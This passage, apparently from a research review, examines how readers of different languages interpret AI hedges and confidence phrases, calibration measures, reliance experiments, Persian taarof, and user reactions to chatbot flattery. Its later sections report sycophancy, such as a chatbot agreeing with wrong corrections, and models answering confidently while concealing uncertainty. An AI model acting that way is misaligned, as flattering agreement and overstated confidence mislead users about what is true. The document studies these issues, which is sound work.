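Bayes' rule doesn't explain everything that Rathi and colleagues found. Their Japanese participants also relied more on strengtheners, whereas in the invented example an unhedged answer is no more convincing in the second culture than in the first. Different numbers could make the example fit this finding. If 99 of the 100 unsure speakers in the second culture hedged, there would be a 98% chance that a speaker who didn't hedge was sure. But if people were generally readier to rely on AI replies in Japanese, they would also rely more on every kind of marker, without reasoning about hedges.

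The readers may also have been right to discount GPT-4o's hedges. The model answered 77% of the Japanese questions correctly and hedged in 59% of its marked answers. If 77% of the marked answers were also correct, at least 61% of the hedged ones were correct, even if every unhedged one was too.

### The rational speech act model

Linguists have a more general version of this reasoning, the *rational speech act* model, which turns Grice's account of implied meaning into probabilities. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, applied it to words such as "might" and "probably". In simplified form, it has three steps:

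1. Literal listener: L₀(φ | u) ∝ P(φ) if φ > θ(u), and 0 otherwise
2. Speaker: S₁(u | φ) ∝ exp(λ × [log L₀(φ | u) − c(u)])
3. Listener who reasons about the speaker: L₁(φ | u) ∝ P(φ) × S₁(u | φ)

Here φ is the probability of the event and u is the phrase. Each phrase has a threshold θ, the lowest probability for which it is true, and a penalty c, which is high for phrases the speaker prefers to avoid. The parameter λ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. The last line is Bayes' rule again, with S₁ in place of the hedging rates in the invented example.

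Schuster and Degen illustrate how a speaker's reluctance to use a phrase affects what listeners should infer, using two speakers for whom "probably" is true above 75% and "almost certainly" above 95%. When the first says it will probably snow, a listener infers a chance between 75% and 95%, because the speaker would have said "almost certainly" if the chance were higher. The second speaker dislikes saying "almost certainly", so the same sentence leaves any chance from 75% to 100% possible. The second speaker may therefore be much more confident than the first, even though both mean the same thing by "probably". Speakers from a linguistic culture where strong claims seem immodest would resemble the second speaker.

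People quickly adjust to speakers in this way. In Schuster and Degen's experiments, participants watched an adult tell a child how likely she was to get a gumball of a certain colour from a machine. After about 20 such remarks, they expected a cautious speaker to use "might" for a 60% chance and a confident speaker to use "probably". In a further experiment, participants' interpretations of the words also shifted.

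Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, came closest to testing the mechanism with AI. Their American participants answered the same geography questions with two agents. One agent mixed moderate phrases with strengtheners, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases from the usually unsure agent 57.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the usually confident one. For "I think it's...", the gap was 18%.

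The average effect is only five points, but the researchers controlled how often each agent hedged, so the difference in surrounding phrases must have caused it. This fits the idea that Japanese readers take a hedge less seriously because they see so many. However, participants formed these expectations about a single agent within minutes. Expectations from a lifetime of speaking Japanese might be stronger, or people might set them aside when talking to a machine.

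Users can learn a particular AI's habits. In an interactive version of the task in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants found out after each choice whether the AI had been right. When its confidence markers were accurate, people relied on 99% of answers with strengtheners and about 1% of hedged answers after 20 rounds. Confident mistakes did lasting harm to people's choices. In another group, five of the AI's strongly worded answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Even in rounds where the markers were accurate, these participants made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 97% for people whose AI was accurate throughout. Most chatbot users never get such prompt feedback, so they probably depend for longer on habits from human conversation.

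Politeness gives listeners a further reason to discount a hedge. In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, a speaker judging someone's poem balances being informative against being kind. The listener has to infer two things at once, how good the poem is and how much the speaker cares about kindness:

L₁(s, φ | w) ∝ S₁(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

In this formula, s is the quality of the poem, w is what the speaker says, and φ now stands for the weight the speaker gives to being informative. A listener who expects a lot of kindness will learn less from "It wasn't bad". Yoon and colleagues note that these expectations, P(φ), plausibly vary by culture, but did not measure them across cultures.

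Readers could easily take the "I think" in the reply to the baker as kindness. They are less likely to do so in the reliance task, where the AI is naming a capital city and isn't contradicting anyone. If Japanese readers discounted hedges in that task, they more likely took them as habit or modesty, and they might discount a hedge even more in a correction, where it could also be kindness.

### Problems with the comparison

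The hedges in Rathi and colleagues' study may not be equally strong across languages. GPT-4o's most common hedges in English included "It could be" and "It might be", while those in Japanese included *da to omou* ("I think it is") and *ga tadashii to omou* ("I think ... is correct"). The French and German annotators put "I think it is" (*je pense que c'est*, *ich denke, dass es ... ist*) in the moderate group. People would probably rely more on "I think it's Tarawa" than on "It might be Tarawa" in any language, so some of the extra reliance on Japanese hedges could come from comparing a stronger phrase with a weaker one. With only five hedges per language, a couple of stronger phrases could make a large difference.

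The selection of annotators makes this hard to rule out. For each language, 15 candidates rated 15 phrases, and the researchers kept the 6 whose ratings best matched their own labels. They then chose three of those based on how long they had taken. This screened out careless work and bots. But a Japanese candidate who thought *da to omou* sounded quite confident might have been rejected for that opinion, even though the study was partly about such opinions. Even after screening, agreement was only fair to moderate, with a kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin.

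The overreliance risk also multiplies error rates on MMLU by reliance rates on questions about obscure capitals. This assumes that people would rely on a confident answer about law or medicine as often as on one about the capital of Kiribati. But Zhou and colleagues found in *Rel-A.I.* that American participants relied on strengtheners 90.1% of the time for mathematics and 83.3% for law. Participants in the reliance task also never saw the answer itself, whereas real users can reject a confident answer that looks wrong.

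When asked for markers, GPT-4o often ignored the requested format, and Rathi and colleagues dropped those answers. They kept 77% of its answers in Japanese, but only 29% in English and 23% in Mandarin. If GPT-4o followed the format more often on easy questions, the English and Mandarin error rates would look too low. The results also don't show how often GPT-4o would hedge in an ordinary Japanese conversation, where most of its answers might be plain.

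Mandarin is missing from the reliance task because the models produced too few hedges in it to test. This is unfortunate because Mandarin had the highest share of strengtheners and the highest error rate among answers containing them. The study did not measure how often Mandarin readers rely on strengtheners, but if they did so at the English rate, GPT-4o's overreliance risk would be about 12%, as high as in Japanese.

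Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the error rates in the table are out of date. The reliance rates may stay accurate for longer because they describe people, although people may also have changed after two more years of using chatbots. If a model were wrong in 3% of its strongly worded Japanese answers, the same reliance rate would give a risk of 2.4%.

Reliance can also differ more between groups reading the same language than between languages. The Americans in *Rel-A.I.* relied on English strengtheners 95.2% of the time, compared with 66.34% for Rathi and colleagues' bilinguals. That 29-point gap is more than twice the 13-point gap between English and Japanese in the table. The phrases and instructions weren't identical, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the table's 78.91% for Japanese as a fixed property of Japanese readers.

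The narrower finding, that the same people rely more on a model's typical Japanese phrases than on its typical English ones, is the most likely to hold up. The explanation for it is much less certain. Researchers could test the explanation by giving Japanese readers one agent that always hedges and another that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong, then checking whether the same phrase leads to different choices.

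### Newer reliance experiments

Recent experiments confirm that hedges can change what people do, but these experiments don't compare languages. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants judged whether an AI had placed the right puzzle piece. They accepted 78.3% of its wrong moves when its messages were generic, 57.1% when the messages described the piece and 36.4% when they also included hedges. They accepted 50.2% in an exploratory condition where a measure of the model's uncertainty determined which messages were hedged. This suggests hedges help less when they depend on a model's imperfect estimate of its uncertainty.

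Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer made people less likely to follow links or search the web.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on reliance that tested how to present advice based on several kinds of data, such as text and images. The experiment was entirely in German, with listings from the German market, so it does not compare languages.

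The newest evidence on Japanese readers comes from ratings of how confident phrases sound, rather than choices about whether to rely on them. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Japanese annotators gave high-certainty phrases lower values than readers of six other languages did, yet Rathi and colleagues' participants relied on such phrases more in Japanese. Both findings can be true, because someone may judge that an AI sounds only 80% sure and still decide that 80% is enough. If so, ratings of how confident a phrase sounds are a poor guide to who will check the answer.

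## Measuring calibration when readers differ

If 70% of the answers an AI marks "probably" are right, the word is well calibrated for readers who take it to mean 70%, but 20 percentage points off for readers who take it to mean 50%. The typical Chinese reader took the IPCC's "likely" to mean 50%.

Most calibration research compares a model's numerical confidence with how often the model is right, without studying readers. But chatbot users usually see words, and to check whether those words are accurate, researchers also need to know what readers take each phrase to mean.

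### Calibration error for a group of readers

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). A researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and an ECE of 0.20 means confidence was off by 20 percentage points on average.

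When a model expresses confidence in words, each phrase can be its own bin, and a group of readers can supply the numbers:

ECE_g = Σ_w (n_w ÷ N) × |acc(w) − r_g(w)|

Here w is a phrase and r_g(w) is the average probability that readers in group g attach to it. This is a simple extension of the first formula rather than an established measure. An invented example with 100 answers shows how it works:

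| Phrase | Answers | Share right | Group A's reading | Group B's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 60 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| "Almost certainly" | 40 | 90% | 95% | 85% |

The error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2 points for group A and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points for group B. Both groups are off by 5 points on "almost certainly", but A trusts those answers slightly too much and B slightly too little. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, which matters to users because too much trust leads to mistakes and too little leads to unnecessary checking.

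Better training can't fix the wording for both groups at once. For any phrase,

|acc − r_A| + |acc − r_B| ≥ |r_A − r_B|

If group A reads "probably" as 70% and group B reads it as 50%, their calibration errors add up to at least 20 points, no matter how often answers marked "probably" are right.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the wording is useful. If a model said "probably" every time and was right 70% of the time, it would have an ECE of 0 with group A, which reads "probably" as 70%, but its wording wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always said "probably" would score 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on how readers rank the phrases by confidence, so it is the same for any two groups that rank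 them alike.

The accuracy of answers containing a phrase, acc(w), can change too. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines a phrase's confidence as this accuracy, regardless of how readers interpret the phrase. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions and got 20 right, so the phrase's confidence was about 65%. Liu and colleagues argue that since people already disagree about such phrases, a model's use of them could still be helpful if it were consistent.

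The test used seven models and seven sets of English questions. The accuracy of answers containing a given confidence phrase on one set predicted their accuracy on new questions from the same set to within about 8 points on average. On questions from a different set, the error was about 18 points. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also hardly carried over between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means an identical order. So a user who learned from experience how far to trust "fairly certain" on general knowledge could badly misjudge it on medical questions.

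### How 560 phrases sounded in seven languages

Alessandra Terranova, Alexandra Birch and Björn Ross of the University of Edinburgh measured how readers interpret models' phrases in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini write correct answers to multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, at four levels of certainty from lowest to high. They picked 20 answers per level in each language, 560 in all.

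Ten native speakers of each language rated the answers in their language. For each answer, they set two sliders between 0 and 100 to show the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to give its answer. The instructions gave the example "I am quite sure the answer is A", with bounds of 60 and 90. The researchers removed annotators who failed an attention check, which left 7 to 10 per language and about 5,000 judgements.

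Terranova and colleagues then summarised the intervals for each phrase as a *Beta distribution*, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They looked for the values that put as much of the curve as possible inside the annotators' intervals:

maximise Σ_i log[F(u_i) − F(l_i)]

Here l_i and u_i are annotator i's lower and upper bounds, and F(x) is the share of the curve below x. Unlike a single average, the curve shows which probabilities readers find plausible. But if all the intervals overlap, a very narrow spike in the overlap scores best, even when every annotator gave a wide interval, so the formula can make a vague phrase look precise.

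The average intervals were:

| Language | Annotators kept | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10 | 47.2% | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3% | 65.6% | 53.5% |
| English | 10 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| French | 10 | 37.2% | 62.5% | 49.9% |
| German | 10 | 36.5% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3% | 59.9% | 47.1% |

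The largest gap between midpoints was 11 points, about half the width of a typical annotator's interval. Differences were clearer at the two ends of the scale. Italian and Hindi readers gave the least certain phrases higher values than readers of the other five languages did, and Japanese readers gave the most certain phrases lower values than any other group did. For moderate phrases, only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly.

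At the second-lowest level, the paper's table puts English and German readings above Hindi and Italian ones, but its text describes Italian and Hindi readings of low-certainty phrases as higher. The table probably has this comparison reversed. It also puts Hindi and Italian above Japanese and Chinese, so if English and German were higher still, they should differ from Japanese and Chinese too. That would make 12 significant pairs, but the paper reports eight.

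The English average is also in doubt. An appendix gives an ECE for the annotated phrases that counts every answer as right, so each result should equal 100% minus the average reading. It does for six languages, but the English ECE of 55.5% implies an average reading of 44.5%, not the 50.0% in the table above. If 44.5% is correct, English readers had the lowest average reading of the seven groups.

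The differences also don't show how linguistic cultures read the same phrase, because the phrases weren't translations of one another. GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language, and a model then revised them to sound more natural, with different instructions for each language. In Italian, for example, the model was told to replace the awkward *b come opzione* ("b as an option") with phrases like *indicherei la b* ("I would indicate b"). If the least certain Italian phrases ended up expressing more confidence than the least certain German ones, Italians would give them higher values even if both groups interpreted confidence the same way.

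This matters less for calibration, because Italian users see Italian phrases, and r_g(w) in the formula is what they take those phrases to mean. But the same few people rated all 80 phrases in a language, so two or three Italians who gave unusually high ratings could have raised the Italian values at every level.

Clumsy Japanese text probably doesn't explain why Japanese readers gave strong phrases unusually low values. Annotators rated the Japanese text 3.99 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.36 for the English text. But the French text scored just as low, and French readers didn't show the same pattern.

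Readers of Japanese also disagreed with one another. For 25% of the Japanese phrases, the annotators' intervals fell into two separate clusters, compared with 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. One such phrase meant "I can't assert it, but it may be a", and another meant "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with b for now". Some annotators put these double hedges near zero and others put them considerably higher. For such phrases, an average across Japanese readers falls between the two clusters and may not describe either group.

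### Readers removed by the attention check

The attention check removed anyone who put the lower bound for a high-certainty phrase below 40%, or the upper bound for a low-certainty phrase above 60%. It was meant to exclude people who moved the sliders carelessly, but it also excludes careful people whose readings are unusual. Someone who thought a strong phrase could mean anything from 35% to 80% would fail, as would someone who took a hedge as modesty and thought the AI might be 70% sure.

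The screening test removed three of the ten Hindi annotators, two of the ten Chinese and one of the ten Japanese, but nobody in the four European-language groups. The first three groups may have had more careless annotators by chance. But the Chinese students in Jinan gave low values to Chinese translations of strong English terms, so some of the people removed may have been interpreting the terms as other speakers of their language do.

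If the removed annotators were sincere, the true differences are probably larger than the reported ones. Hindi readers still gave high readings of low-certainty phrases after the check removed the highest ones. The check also removed the lowest readings of high-certainty phrases, and Japanese readers still gave low ones. It could have completely hidden a difference in the Chinese results.

Researchers could use safer checks that don't depend on what a phrase means, such as asking annotators to move a slider to 30, or they could show the same phrase twice. A careless person would probably answer differently the second time, whereas a careful person with an unusual reading would repeat it. They could also publish the results with and without the people who failed. Selecting annotators who agreed with the researchers' labels, as Rathi and colleagues did, creates a similar problem.

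### Why Japanese readers can hear less confidence and rely more

The low Japanese values for strong phrases are compatible with the greater reliance on Japanese answers that Rathi and colleagues found, because the two studies asked different questions. Terranova and colleagues told annotators to judge only how likely the AI *seemed to think* its answer was correct, whereas Rathi and colleagues' participants decided whether to use the answer.

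After judging how sure the AI sounds, a reader still has to use that judgement to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, then decide whether that is likely enough to skip looking it up.

In an invented example, a Japanese reader thinks an answer sounds 75% sure but expects the AI to be modest, so gives it an 85% chance of being right. An English reader thinks an equivalent answer sounds 85% sure but expects some exaggeration, so gives it a 75% chance. If both want at least 80% before they rely on an answer, only the Japanese reader will use it. The same would happen if neither adjusted for modesty or exaggeration, but the Japanese reader were satisfied with 70% and the English reader wanted 90%.

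The annotations offer some evidence about where the difference arises. Rathi and colleagues suggested that Japanese readers discount hedges because they are so common in Japanese. If so, hedged answers should still sound fairly sure to them, and the Japanese annotators should have given hedged phrases higher values than the English annotators did. Instead, they gave moderate phrases lower values, and their values for the two weakest levels did not differ significantly from the English annotators'. Japanese readers may well recognise the doubt in a hedge and rely on the answer anyway, either because they have more confidence in it than its wording expresses or because they accept more risk.

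This is only suggestive, since the two studies used different people and different phrases. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking the same people how sure the AI seems, how likely its answer is to be right, and whether they would look it up.

Which of these numbers goes into the reader-indexed formula also matters. Suppose the answers in the invented example are right 85% of the time. The Japanese reader thinks they sound 75% sure, which gives an error of 10 points. But the same reader believes they are 85% likely to be right, which is correct. If a developer removed the 10-point error by making the Japanese wording stronger, this reader would trust the answers too much.

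### Four ways to get a confidence estimate from a model

Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 versions of openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. They compared four ways of finding out how confident a model was:

| Method | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model assigns to the option letter it chooses (A, B, C or D) |
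| Repeated sampling | The share of ten attempts that give the most common answer |
| Stated number | A percentage the model writes next to its answer |
| Hedge | A phrase the model writes, converted into a number using annotators' readings of similar phrases |

Only the hedge method takes readers into account. The conversion missed the annotators' average reading of a phrase by 7.5 points on average.

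Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and then stated numbers. Models tended to state percentages in multiples of five. Their hedges and stated numbers sometimes implied less than 25% confidence, although guessing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time.

Even the token probabilities got worse when the prompt asked for a hedge and gave five examples. They were off by about 28 points, compared with about 11 for an ordinary prompt. The examples may have contributed. One pairs the correct answer that antihistamines treat allergies with the phrase "with very little confidence", and another pairs a correct answer with a firm belief. A model that followed these examples would learn to attach phrases to answers without regard to how likely the answers were to be right.

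Token probabilities also work unusually well in multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is a single letter. In ordinary text, they partly measure how predictable the wording is. When the researchers gave five models 500 questions per language without answer options, the confidence conveyed by hedges differed from accuracy by 49 points, and token probabilities differed from it by 54. The hedged answers were right 25% of the time, so if the models were overconfident throughout, their hedges conveyed about 74% confidence on average.

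*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a larger comparison of 80 models, also found that hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities or stated numbers. Hedges may therefore be a reasonable choice for everyday chat, but an average error of 49 points is too large for anyone to rely on the wording of these particular models.

Across the four methods, models were on average significantly better calibrated in English than in any other language except French. This is partly because they got more English questions right, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. But language still predicted calibration error after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

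Some of the English advantage must come from the models, because it also appeared in token probabilities, which involve no readers. For hedges, the gap could come from the model's accuracy, its choice of phrases or how readers interpret those phrases. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need the reader-indexed ECE for each language and readers' judgements of closely matched phrases.

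### Model calibration outside English

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six model families in over 100 languages and also found worse calibration outside English. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports that many methods of estimating confidence work less well in other languages or need retraining for each one.

One likely cause is *instruction tuning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers to follow requests. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small models mainly on widely used languages, then tested them on the same questions in 42 languages. With one of the training sets, the results were:

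| Model | Accuracy before and after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

After tuning, the models became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. In Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy stayed the same. But on a harder test in 29 languages, Mistral's calibration improved slightly, with its expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.150 to 0.132.

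*Label smoothing*, the remedy in the last column, changes the training target. Ordinarily, the model learns to give the correct next token a probability of 1. With 10% smoothing, the target becomes 0.9 for the correct token, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over all tokens. This discourages extreme confidence, and it worked in languages missing from the tuning data. These figures all come from token probabilities, though, so they don't measure whether a Yoruba speaker would see more accurate hedges.

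The language a model reasons in also affects its calibration. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, tested nine methods in 22 languages. When they left the questions in less widely used languages but had the models reason in English, the calibration gap with widely used languages closed. They conclude that the models mostly understood the questions but were weak at generating text in those languages.

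Alfarano and colleagues found stated confidence to be the best method for larger models, whereas Terranova and colleagues found stated numbers to be the worst. Differences between the tests could explain this. Terranova and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters and asked for an answer without an explanation, while Alfarano and colleagues had models reason at length before answering.

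Better reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model's answer will show its uncertainty. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that considered several possible meanings of a Swahili question while reasoning, then answered confidently without mentioning them. A Swahili speaker reading that answer would have no reason to check whether the model had misunderstood the question.

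How a model interprets probability words affects how well it can summarise or translate a forecast. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2026), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal tested models from 2023 on 17 English expressions and their Chinese translations. They put each expression into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model for a probability. GPT-4's English answers differed significantly from those of 123 people surveyed in English on 12 of the 17 expressions. For "likely", the medians were 15 percentage points apart.

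Switching the prompts to Chinese changed most answers only slightly, but the probability given to "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For "we doubt", it moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, trained mostly on Chinese text, was 40 points from the human median for "we doubt". *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that median as 20%, so ERNIE must have put the phrase at about 60%.

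The translation is a likely cause, because the common Chinese verb for "doubt", 怀疑 (*huáiyí*), can also mean "suspect". "We suspect they will launch before us" suggests that they probably will.

Tang and colleagues had no Chinese readers to compare with, so they judged the Chinese answers against the English survey. If 可能 stood for "likely" in the test, a model that gave it a probability of 50%, as people in Jinan did for "likely", would appear wrong by that standard. The format of the question can also cause errors. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, models sometimes gave higher numbers to less likely events, so the researchers explained both ends of the scale in the prompt.

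### Guessing by current models

Today's leading models are far more accurate than the small ones in these calibration studies, but many still guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent evaluation firm, measures this with what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

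Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the test, at 4% on certain settings. Rates can change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the test.

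Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67. If this is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered 12% of questions wrongly and left 9% unanswered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, would then be about 57%. A very knowledgeable model can therefore still guess at most of what it doesn't know.

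These rates affect how far users should trust a plain answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and neither hedges nor gives partial answers. The first has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers 1.6 of the other 40 questions wrongly and declines the rest, and about 97% of its answers are right. The second has a rate of 59%, so it gives 23.6 wrong answers, and only about 72% of its answers are right. Someone who took every plain answer as 97% certain would be well calibrated for the first model and 25 points too trusting of the second.

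The reader-indexed formula can treat a plain answer as one more phrase, but the data on how readers interpret plain answers is missing. Every answer that Terranova and colleagues showed their annotators expressed some confidence or doubt, so their study doesn't show how sure an AI seems to readers of different languages when it expresses neither.

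## How agreement and warmth are read, and when they raise trust

An English speaker who says "yes" while someone else is talking may mean "I agree" or just "go on, I'm listening". People can also say "yes" to a request out of politeness, with no intention of doing what was asked. Listeners usually tell these meanings apart by timing and tone, but those cues differ between languages, as does how often people use words of agreement.

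Japanese listeners make frequent short responses, called *aizuchi*, while another person talks. These include *hai* and *ee*, which dictionaries translate as "yes", but during an explanation they mostly show that the listener is following. A visitor who hears six of them in a sales pitch may wrongly think the customer has accepted six points. *Hai* also confirms whatever a question assumes. A Japanese speaker who is staying at home can answer "Aren't you coming?" with *hai*, meaning "that's right, I'm not", where an English speaker would say "no".

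A chatbot doesn't need to show that it is following, because its reply arrives all at once. But many replies open with "Absolutely" or "Great question". A reader used to *aizuchi* may take such an opening to mean that the message was received, while another reader may take it as a judgment of its content. This is a guess based on human conversation.

Agreement is also poor evidence if the speaker would have agreed anyway. Suppose 60 of the 100 things a user tells a chatbot are right. One chatbot agrees with 57 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so when it agrees, the user is right 88% of the time (57 ÷ 65). Another agrees with the same 57 but also with 36 of the wrong ones, so when it agrees, the user is right 61% of the time (57 ÷ 93), barely more than the 60% the user gets right overall. A user who expects "yes" to be a courtesy will trust the first chatbot's agreement too little,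 while one who expects it to be a judgement will trust the second's too much.

### Ritual offers in Persian

*Taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, includes offers that people expect each other to decline. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank the driver and leave, but an Iranian passenger would recognise the ritual and insist on paying.

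Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether language models know these rules. They wrote role-play scenarios based on 15 academic and cultural references, had GPT-4 produce variations, and asked five native speakers to review them. Each of the 450 scenarios gave a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark. For example, the model might play an employee whose boss, getting up for coffee, offers a cup, which the employee is expected to decline at first. In other scenarios taarof would be out of place, as when an employee brings everyone a traditional drink and the chief executive would offend by refusing it. GPT-4 judged whether each answer met the expectation, and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

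The researchers tested five models from 2024 and gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each group:

| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. They accepted offers straight away, accepted compliments and made direct requests, all of which are polite in English. An automatic politeness checker rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of those answers met Persian expectations.

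Those figures come from scenarios written in English. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These models had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English answers showed. Llama 3's score rose by only 13 points, but further training on suitable and unsuitable replies also improved its behaviour.

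The benchmark tests whether a model can act like an Iranian, not how Iranians read a chatbot. A user who writes "please don't trouble yourself" may want the chatbot to offer again, but a chatbot that takes the words literally will drop the subject. A user could also dismiss a chatbot's enthusiastic agreement as ritual, or might expect no taarof from a machine at all. Native speakers gave the expected answer only about four times in five, so the rules leave some room for judgement even between people.

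### Agreement, flattery and enthusiasm

The baker could read "That's a great point about the holidays" as agreement, flattery or enthusiasm. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found that people distinguish between the three, and that only two are associated with a change in trust.

Rehani and colleagues recruited 877 people in three samples through the online platform Prolific. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The first sample rated it on 30 statements, partly drawn from English dictionary definitions of "sycophancy". The researchers then cut these to eight, which fell into three groups. In the second and third samples, some chatbots had instructions to agree with and flatter the user, and others to challenge the user.

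The table shows how each group of statements correlated with trust in the chatbot and with how empathetic it seemed. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each cell gives the correlation for the second sample, then the third.

| Facet | Example statement | Trust | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 |
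| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People who saw more flattery trusted the chatbot less, and people who saw more enthusiasm trusted it more. Agreement by itself made no difference to trust, which makes sense because a chatbot that supports someone's view may be right to do so.

The correlations don't show whether trust or the judgment of tone came first. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may see enthusiasm where a suspicious reader sees flattery. The participants were also judging other people's conversations, and flattery is probably easier to spot when it's aimed at someone else.

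Rehani and colleagues worked in English and did not compare countries, but their result suggests how cultural differences might work. What people consider "excessive" depends on what they are used to. If readers in one linguistic culture hear "great point" as flattery and readers in another hear it as ordinary enthusiasm, the phrase could lower trust in the first culture and raise it in the second. To test this, researchers would first need to check that the eight statements fall into the same three groups in other languages. They might not in a language whose word for "sycophant" stresses fear of a superior, for example.

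Users disagree about what to call the behaviour. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and studied a selection closely. Some writers found the praise irritating and learned to skip the first line of every answer. Others saw it as friendliness, and people dealing with trauma or isolation described it as valuable support. One writer complained that ChatGPT answered every correction with "You're correct", even when the correction was wrong, and said they no longer trusted its evaluations. This writer was in the same position as the user with the second chatbot in the invented example.

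The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10% was positive. These figures are rough because they come from counting words from emotion lists. The forum is mainly in English, and the researchers did not record where its users lived. People who post about flattery also have stronger feelings about it than most users, so the near-even split can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users, whatever their language.

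### What Americans choose when they can compare

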